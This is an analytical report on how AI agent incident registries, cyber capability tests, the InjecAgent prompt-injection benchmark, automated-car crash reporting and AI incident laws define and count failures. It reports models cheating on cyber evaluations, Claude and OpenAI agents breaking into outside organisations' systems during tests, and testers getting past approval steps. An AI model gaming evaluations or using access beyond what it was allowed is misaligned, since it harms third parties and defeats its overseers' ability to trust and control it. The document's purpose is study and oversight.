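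Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories drawn from a year of tests on working agents. They cover tampered plugins, hijacked goals, agents that claim false authority over other agents, deceptive images, contaminated sessions, abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, and agents that reveal how they work. The first six describe an adversary's actions. The seventh could happen without an adversary, but Microsoft's concern is that an attacker would use the information.

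No new category covers an agent that does damage when everyone involved means well. The gap is weak evidence about how common such damage is, because the red team's job was mainly to attack. Microsoft reports that its testers got past human approval steps at "very high frequency", but doesn't say how many times they tried. It also advises other red teams to make the seven categories mandatory. Teams that follow this advice will presumably find more failures of these seven kinds, and those findings will then look like good evidence for keeping the categories.

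### Testing for a threshold

OpenAI calls a model's cybersecurity skills "Critical" if the model can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The "failure" in this scheme is an ability, defined before testing begins. A model can reach the threshold without hurting anybody, but to establish that it has, testers must let it attempt such attacks.

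The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is about an ability of this kind. The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

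Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were below 78%, a streak this long would occur less than one time in 20, since 0.78 to the 12th power is about 0.05. The calculation applies only to runs under the same conditions, and the AI Security Institute warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. The results suit the question of a threshold, because a developer needs to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed. They are much less useful to an insurer who wants to know how many companies will suffer a break-in next year.

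The choice of unit can also change a success rate considerably. On an earlier and easier network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, or 30%. The AI Security Institute also counted steps, and the model completed an average of 22 out of 32, or 69%. The 30% figure is better for judging whether the model could take over a network unaided, while the 69% figure would be useful to someone who expected a human to help with the remaining steps.

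The choice of tasks matters too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that the model's results on real software and hardware vary with the difficulty of the challenge, though not in the expected order. OpenAI instead measured the share of forbidden requests that its model refused.

| Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | No successful runs | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2), 11 of 11 completed (GPT-6) | Break-ins to one simulated network |
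| Irregular | 14% easy, 15% medium, 17% hard, none of the elite | 63% easy, 30% medium, 39% hard, none of the elite | Challenges solved on real systems |
| OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% | Refusals on a chosen set of attempts to get forbidden help |

A company could truthfully describe Astra by any of these figures. OpenAI's reported refusal rate comes from its own cyber jailbreak tests, so it may not hold for attempts that those tests leave out. Testers must also check how a model reached its goal before they count a success. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

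Anthropic's reports tie categories even more closely to release decisions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was at CB-1 and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

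Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, which is for general use, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which is for vetted customers. A single failure rate for "the model" would therefore be ambiguous. A similar problem applies to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, and used a version with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

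Sometimes a test causes a real incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A taxonomy that files all test results under "possible harm" and all accidents under "actual harm" has no obvious place for these break-ins. The September report on Fable and Mythos raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change the company attributed to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behave in cybersecurity tests.

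### One registry for tests and accidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) combines test results and accidents in one collection and labels which is which. It is meant to show people who design security tests for agents which real failures the tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE records, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court documents, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source to support them.

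The registry includes an event only if it involves something specific to agents, such as the use of a tool or authority that a user has delegated. It therefore leaves out deepfakes, disputes over training data and most jailbreaks, which make up much of the news-based collections. One record can stand for an event, a campaign, a coordinated security notice or a flaw, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as a flaw that nobody exploited.

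For each record, Kumar and colleagues asked separately whether a real party had suffered a consequence and how the event had become known. They distinguish four disclosure routes. An "in the wild" record describes an attack or attempted attack outside a test. A "safety failure" involves no adversary, as when a coding agent deletes a customer's database. In a responsible disclosure, somebody reports a flaw or a specific threat in a product. In a research demonstration, researchers show that a failure can happen.

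| Disclosure route | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Whole registry | 487 | 184 | 38% |

A careless headline might say that 38% of AI agent incidents cause harm. Someone who kept only the attacks and the failures without an adversary would get 179 out of 202, or 89%. Someone who kept only the disclosures and demonstrations would get 5 out of 285, or 2%. The overall figure is an average of those two, weighted by how many records of each sort the registry happens to contain:

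**0.38 = (202 ÷ 487) × 0.89 + (285 ÷ 487) × 0.02**

If security researchers had published twice as many findings, adding another 285 with the same outcomes, 189 of the registry's 772 records would show harm. The share would fall to 24% without any agent becoming safer. A year with more field incidents and fewer conference papers would raise the share. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading the registry's yearly figures as a trend in risk.

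The registry strongly supports the idea that sources matter more than purpose. The same people applied the same rules and definitions to all 487 records, yet the share with realised harm ranges from 1% to 95% depending on how the cases became known. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a flaw that a researcher reports before anyone has exploited it will seldom have hurt anybody. But the route does not determine whether a case involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues recorded none in 18 of the attacks in the wild, while one research demonstration ran code on 16 people's computers without their consent.

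### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

The registry also labels how independently a system acted. An assistant helps with something the user is doing. An approval-gated copilot asks for approval before taking an important step. A semi-autonomous system carries out several steps of a task the user has handed over, and a fully autonomous one keeps running without a person approving each action.

For this comparison, Kumar and colleagues used the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. Harm occurred in 8% of the records involving assistants, 8% of those involving copilots that need approval, 24% of those involving semi-autonomous systems and 54% of those involving fully autonomous ones. A manager who saw only these numbers might well conclude that more autonomy makes an agent more dangerous.

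But the disclosure routes differ across the four groups in nearly the same way. The last column of the next table shows what the harm shares would be if autonomy made no difference once the route was known. It uses the same averages for every group, 83% (78 of 94) for attacks and non-adversarial failures and 1% (3 of 242) for disclosures and demonstrations.

| System | Records | Attacks and failures without an adversary | Observed harm share | Share expected from route alone |
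|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 8% | 8% |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 24% | 26% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 54% | 47% |

The mix of routes reproduces most of the pattern. Researchers have published dozens of demonstrations and disclosures about assistants, which lower that group's harm share, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous systems began with a real attack or failure. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the whole registry, calculating what each group's share would be if it had the registry's overall mix of routes. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the steady rise disappeared. They do not treat these as precise estimates. The 41% for approval-gated systems depends on only three records of attacks and failures.

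None of this shows that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents do fail more often, more of their records will arrive as failures without an adversary, and adjusting for route will remove part of the effect the analyst is looking for. The autonomy label may also exaggerate the link. Coders judged autonomy by what the system did during the event, so a product may look more autonomous in a mishap that nobody stopped in time than it would in normal use. Settling this would require knowing how many agents of each kind were running and how many tasks they carried out, and the registry does not have those figures.

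### Tests that always include an attacker

Kumar and colleagues used the registry for its intended purpose on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests how well agents resist prompt injection, the kind of attack behind the Copilot flaw. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines each of 17 ordinary requests with each of 62 malicious instructions, which gives 1,054 tests. Each request uses a different tool to fetch outside material.

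They sorted the malicious instructions by what the attacker wants. Thirty would harm the user directly, through money, physical devices or damage to data. The other 32 would steal private information. For direct harm, an attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful one. For theft, the agent must both collect the information and send it to the attacker. The main measure is:

**attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ valid outputs**

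An output is invalid if, for instance, the agent ignores the required format or repeats a step. Suppose an agent gives 600 valid outputs in the 1,054 tests and falls for 150 attacks. The attack success rate is 25%, but it would be 14% if the invalid outputs counted. Zhan and colleagues had good reason to leave them out, because otherwise an agent unable to follow any instructions would look secure. The rate also depends on how forceful the malicious instructions are. For one agent built on GPT-4, a current model at the time, it rose from 24% to 47% when the instructions were made more forceful.

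The audit found that the 1,054 tests cover little of the registry, matching only three of its 12 product types. Workplace assistants and browser agents each account for 434 tests and coding agents for 186. These totals reflect the number of tools of each type (seven, seven and three), with 62 instructions per tool. Matching the tests to types also takes some judgement, because they all run in one generic agent framework and, taken literally, would count as a single type.

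The more important gap is that every test contains an attacker. An agent could resist every attack in InjecAgent and still delete files or publish something without anyone asking it to. Of the registry's 184 records with realised harm, 87 (47%) had no adversary, though that figure includes physical machines that do not use generative AI. In the narrower group of 336 records, 34 of the 81 with realised harm (42%) had no adversary.

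This is not a fault in the work of Zhan and colleagues, who set out to measure one kind of attack, but a good score should not be treated as evidence of general safety. Kumar and colleagues note that another benchmark, AgentDojo, also bases its security cases on adversaries, and that a third, AgentHarm, covers users with harmful aims. To fill the gap, they suggest tests that contain no malicious material but vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its chances to recover from a mistake. They also say that the number of records in a category should not decide how many tests it gets.

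### How far to trust the registry

One person made or settled all the initial labels, and a second then checked every record with those labels in view. This is a reasonable way to catch slips, but it can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed, and Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement score. They mark 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent itself acted. The share of agent actions with realised harm could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how one settles those cases.

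The registry also relies heavily on a few publishers. One website run by an independent security researcher supplied 75 of the 336 records in the narrower group, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Without that site, the share of the group's records with realised harm rises from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it reaches 40%, and only 166 records remain. One prolific researcher who finds many flaws before attackers do can therefore make agents look noticeably less harmful. The searches were in English, so the registry probably includes few failures that only the non-English press covered.

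Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Their main conclusion works against any interest the company might have in making agents look dangerous, since they spend much of the paper explaining why the registry can't measure danger. Their comparison with InjecAgent deserves more caution. They use the registry to supply scenarios for their own method of generating tests, so they benefit if existing tests look incomplete. However, readers can easily check for themselves that all 1,054 InjecAgent tests involve an attacker.

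Kumar and colleagues wanted details that the general incident databases don't consistently collect, so they created fields for which tools an agent could use and whether a safeguard worked. The tool-access field is marked "unknown" in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources don't establish what happened to the safeguards.

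## Crash and disengagement reports for automated cars

Kumar and colleagues left so many fields "unknown" because the team relied on what other people had chosen to publish. A government agency can order companies to fill in the fields, and two American agencies have done so for automated cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing the cars in the state. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make manufacturers recall unsafe vehicles anywhere in the country. Many of the same companies report to both agencies, so most differences between the two collections must come from something other than which companies report.

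Until 2026, the California DMV collected reports of disengagements, which are occasions when a human or the system itself ends automated driving. Companies also had to report their test miles, so disengagement rates could be calculated, but they largely decided for themselves which disengagements to count. NHTSA collects crash reports and defines a reportable crash precisely, but does not ask how far the cars have driven.

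### What the agencies ask for

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. Millions of private cars have a Level 2 system.

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report certain crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed control back a second before the impact. A company may also have to report a crash in which the automated car touched nothing, for example if it brakes abruptly and two cars collide behind it. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if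 its only source is an unverified complaint or a news story.

| | California disengagement reports, until 2026 | NHTSA crash reports, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To oversee road testing | To find safety defects |
| Trigger | Automated driving ends because the technology failed or safety required it | A crash with specified consequences |
| Counting unit | One disengagement | Usually one crash |
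| Deadline | Once a year | Five days for serious crashes, the 15th of the next month for lesser ones |
| Main fields | Place, circumstances, who ended automated driving and why | Vehicle, software version, speed, damage, injuries and a written narrative |
| Mileage | Required | Not collected |

A near miss could appear in the California reports but not in NHTSA's, which require an impact. Some failures of automated cars involve no impact. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), NHTSA's head told companies in July 2026 to deal with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. A car that blocks a fire engine may do serious harm without producing a crash report. NHTSA can investigate such cases, but it has to learn of them some other way.

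### One word, several readings

California's old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted a deactivation when the technology failed or when safe operation required a human to take over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The DMV seems to have used both of these different tests.

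Suppose a test driver takes the wheel near a school because children are playing by the kerb. The car has done nothing wrong so far, and nobody knows whether it would have. One company might report the takeover because it judged that safety required it, and another might leave it out as ordinary caution. Two companies with identical cars could therefore report very different disengagement rates. If each has 100 such takeovers in 100,000 miles, a company that reports them all has one disengagement every 1,000 miles, while a company that reports only the five it considers necessary has one every 20,000 miles.

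Apple's reported disengagements fell sharply in 2018 when the company changed which ones it counted. Its report for that year listed nearly 70,000, because it had counted almost every disengagement until July. It then began counting only "important" ones, and told the DMV it had recorded 28 of those in about 56,000 miles. Apple's cars may have improved that summer, but better driving could not plausibly explain so large a drop.

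The measure also gave companies a poor incentive, because their figures looked better when test drivers waited to see what would happen instead of intervening early out of caution.

The California DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but people used them that way because they contained both a disengagement count and a mileage. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared companies using the 2025 figures, in which Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles. It also noted that Nuro's total had risen from 103 the year before. The rise may reflect more driving, a stricter reading of the rule or worse software, and the two totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

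The reports also left out most of the driving. They covered only cars on testing permits, which drove 4,498,066 miles in the year to November 2024 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). The total for the following year was more than 9 million miles (California DMV, 2026). In calendar 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 18.5 million miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles with nobody at the wheel, mostly as a commercial taxi service. Once a company's cars were good enough to carry paying passengers, the reports therefore no longer covered much of their driving.

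### Cars that report their own crashes

NHTSA published its first figures in June 2022. Companies had reported 130 crashes of cars with automated driving systems. In 108 of them the car collided with another vehicle, and 11 involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. One crash caused serious injuries, and 108 caused no injuries. For Level 2 systems, 98 reports contained information about injuries, and 11 of those involved an alleged serious injury or death.

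Companies had to report even minor crashes of fully automated cars but only fairly serious crashes of Level 2 cars, so those numbers don't establish that Level 2 cars crash far more severely. Most of the Level 2 reports also lacked information about injuries. NHTSA's accompanying summary counted 392 Level 2 crashes in all.

Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes. Its cars send data to the company automatically, so it can learn of a crash within minutes. Many other makers learn of one only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. If one maker learns of 90% of its crashes and another of 15%, the first will report six times as many even if both fleets have the same number of crashes.

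NHTSA warned in 2022 that the data "cannot be used to compare" the safety of manufacturers, because of these differences and because the agency had no figures for the number of vehicles or miles driven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that now hosts the data, repeats the warning at length. A company that installs better monitoring will look more dangerous in these tables, even though an agency looking for defects would want that monitoring.

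The agencies' purposes explain why one collected reports of takeovers and the other, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes. The source of the reports also matters. Every company answers the same NHTSA questions for the same purpose, but the number of reports still depends heavily on how each company finds out about its crashes.

### What a company can leave out

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions its makers built it for), and the narrative. A company must mark the exact words it wants withheld from the narrative and justify the request separately. The agency publishes the other fields, apart from personal information, largely as companies submit them.

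The three fields are among the most useful for finding causes. Unlike AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, NHTSA has a field for the software version, but outsiders may find it blank. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found some redaction in nearly all the narratives, and companies had blacked out a few completely. The study was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

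A company can also write a misleading narrative. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to NHTSA's 2024 consent order with Cruise, the company's first reports of the crash left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November 2024 the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

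The omission changed the kind of failure the report described. Without the dragging, the report described a reckless human driver and an automated car that could hardly have avoided the collision. The missing detail would have shown that the car's software could move the vehicle with a person trapped beneath it. Cruise later recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a collision, so the report had left out evidence of the kind of defect the order is meant to uncover.

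NASA protects pilots who admit mistakes, but a car company that reports to NHTSA gives evidence to the agency that can order a recall. Much of the report also becomes public, so an injured person's lawyers can read it. The law discourages omissions with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's civil penalty was roughly 1% of that maximum. We can't tell from one case how often companies leave out awkward facts, and the published data would not reveal undiscovered omissions.

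### New thresholds

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. The changes most likely to affect the counts are these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death or hospital treatment | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days, update when there is news |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | Any involvement counts | A vehicle must strike them |
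| Level 2 crash in which a vehicle needs towing | Reportable | Not reportable on that ground alone |
| Minor damage, automated driving system | All crashes | Damage over $1,000, or the automated car was alone or struck something |
| Several companies responsible for one car | Each reports | Usually one reports |

The rule on minor damage mainly removes crashes in which another vehicle bumps an automated car and does little harm. NHTSA still requires a report of minor damage if the automated car caused it by driving into something. This suits an agency looking for defects, because when another driver scrapes a parked automated car, a defect in that car is seldom the cause.

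The new threshold also makes the old and new data hard to compare. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes from before the change, and the automated car was the striking vehicle in 68 of them, or 9%. If the new threshold had removed half of the other crashes, that share would have risen to about 17% with no change in how the cars drove. Anyone who plots the share across June 2025 could mistake the effect of the new rule for worse driving by the software.

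Duplicate reports inflated the earlier counts. General Motors and Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, and Waymo's contractor for test drivers filed its own reports alongside Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and found that they described only 977 incidents. The new rule should reduce duplication, although two companies with different information about a crash may still both have to report it.

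Total reports have probably not fallen. Wiacek's (2026) NHTSA analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes of automated driving systems in roughly the first four years of the order. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, prepared in 2026 to renew the order, estimates that companies will now have to report about 5,425 such crashes a year, plus 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. The order became narrower, so the growth presumably comes mostly from more cars on the road. In Phoenix, Waymo alone went from 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

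In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order. IIHS (2026) replied that companies should have to report their monthly mileage in each location, and that NHTSA should stop them from redacting whole narratives. In May the agency decided to keep the order as it was, saying it had struck the right balance between information and paperwork. It estimates that the 2025 changes cut the time companies spend on reports from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. NHTSA may well be right that it can find defects without mileage, since an engineer can diagnose a fault from one well-documented crash.

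California made a more drastic change on 28 April 2026, when it adopted regulations that end disengagement reporting because the DMV had concluded that the figures offered no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report a system failure when a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably and a test driver takes over. They must also report hard braking, immobilised cars, and miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

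The new definition should exclude the precautionary takeover near the school, but companies could still disagree about what counts as a malfunction. For example, every component might work while the software misjudges a cyclist's speed and the test driver brakes in time. An engineer would probably learn more from that near miss than from a broken sensor.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) aligns the state's collision reports with NHTSA's, and the DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* copies the federal fields, including the boxes for claiming that the narrative is confidential. Categories that NHTSA chose for finding defects will therefore also shape how California oversees its permits.

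### What mileage makes possible

Teoh and colleagues wanted to know whether driverless cars crash more often than human drivers, a question the order was not meant to answer. They needed mileage, and only Waymo publishes it for driverless cars. They also needed to make the crashes comparable, because human drivers report about half of their crashes to the police, while an automated car's owner may have to report a scratched bumper.

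After removing duplicates, the researchers read the narratives of the remaining 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, such as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car. They excluded two more because the narratives had too little information. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company's fame. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

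By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on the inclusion rule. The next table shows Waymo's rate under different rules, calculated from the study's counts, with the human rate fixed at 4.06.

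| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every driverless crash in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The top row is an unfair comparison because it sets every Waymo crash, however minor, against only the human crashes that were reported to the police. But someone who downloaded the data and divided by the mileage would get much the same answer, since adjusting for mileage doesn't correct for the difference in which crashes are counted.

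The researchers' judgement has some support. The original reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". The researchers also erred towards caution by counting every "maybe" against Waymo. The pattern for injuries was similar, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, though about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no one inside who could be injured.

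Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the results apply only to its cars. In the group marked "yes" or "maybe", Cruise had 50 crashes and Waymo had 89, but without Cruise's mileage we can't tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

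Researchers who lack mileage data can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA, and acknowledges that it cannot estimate crash rates. Readers could easily confuse a crash type's share with its rate, as the IIHS figures show. Two-vehicle collisions in which another car hit the Waymo from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes (13 of 64), compared with 11% for human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars were hit this way 40% less often than human drivers, although with only 13 cases the researchers could not rule out that the true rates were equal. The share was higher because Waymo's rate for other crashes was even further below the human rate.

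## Incident reports and company filings made under legal duties

NHTSA's order covers only vehicles, but legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written reporting duties for AI more broadly. They had to define in statute what counts as an incident, because a company that misreads the law may be fined. The AI Incident Database can leave that decision to its editors, since volunteers face no penalty for misreading its rules.

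### Three laws and two definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the AI Act's definitions, lists four outcomes that make an incident or malfunction a "serious incident": a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One of these must have happened, so near misses do not count. The harm need not be physical, so a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects women could cause a serious incident.

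The duty to report applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes many tools for hiring and policing. The pharmacy's assistant may well fall outside that class, and if so, its provider would not have this duty even if a child had died.

The deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days run from the day the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, learns of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report earlier if it establishes that the system probably played a part, and allows it to send an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes until it has told the authorities.

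Article 73 makes an exception for medical devices, whose makers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, presumably because the law on medical devices already covers injuries. A table of Article 73 reports could therefore include a diagnostic tool that discriminated against some patients but omit one that caused deaths.

California's law concerns a much smaller group of companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

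- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

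Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. Loss of control alone is not reportable. If a model escaped its developer's control for a month but injured nobody and did not deceive the developer, the company would not have to report it unless the damage was enormous.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Whether a harm meets the threshold can therefore depend on how incidents are counted. If a model's cyberattack on one hospital network killed 51 patients, it would pass the threshold. If the model instead attacked 51 hospitals over a year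 and killed one patient in each, lawyers could argue about whether that was one incident or 51.

The same statute defines "critical safety incident" a second time, in its part on whistleblowers. That version also covers less powerful models and cases where stolen weights lead only to property damage. The law protects staff who manage the risk of such incidents, so the definition helps determine which employees are covered. The wider definition protects more staff, but using it throughout the statute would mean more paperwork for developers, so the legislators had a reason to want both.

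New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies California's reporting definition almost word for word. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version instead used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers much less time to report incidents than California does.

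| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models with a link to New York |
| Deception without injury | Not reportable in itself | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Loss of control without injury | Not reportable in itself | Only if it causes over $1 billion of damage | Same as California |
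| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach of law | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Same as California |
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No routine publication of reports | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |

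Only one of the three duties, California's, is straightforwardly in force in December 2026. The California law took effect on 1 January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March, the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but the act does not apply until 1 January 2027.

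In the EU, the duty to report a high-risk AI system's failures seems to have begun before most of the other rules about such systems, so a provider could reasonably ask what it must do until the rest apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, but a week before that date an amending law postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, says that some rules will wait until 2028. Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, according to CMS (2026). Developers of the most powerful of these models report serious incidents to the Commission's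 AI Office.

The forms reflect different purposes. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. That may be enough for an emergency office deciding whether to act, but it doesn't include the model's version or the cause. The European Commission's draft template, which Sidhu and colleagues examined, has fields for serial numbers, software versions, what went wrong and the likely cause, with the definitive cause left to a final report. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability among the aims of the duty. These aims can conflict, because early warning requires quick, frank reports, and a company that expects to be held accountable has reasons to delay or withhold information.

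In California and New York, members of the public can also report incidents. The authorities must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review the public's. They therefore have no duty to review an incident that the developer hasn't noticed, even if a member of the public reports it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) explains that OpenAI's security researchers were running a test without enough safeguards to keep the models out of another company's systems. Other developers then looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had detected or disclosed.

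California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The statute's wording makes this understandable, because it does not list breaking into another company as a reportable incident. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can qualify only if the model also deceived its developer to get around controls.

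OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but had no duty to report the same event in another jurisdiction. It may have notified the EU partly out of caution, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the source of the information doesn't easily explain the difference, because OpenAI had the same knowledge in both cases.

Neither law required an independent investigation, and the investigations that followed were voluntary and limited. GovAI says they produced concrete lessons about building safer systems but left important questions unanswered because their scope was narrow. It also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that were breached and government testers. The statutory reports are mostly confidential, so they could not have informed the public directly, but it is still a poor sign for a reporting system if the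 year's best-known failures became known in other ways.

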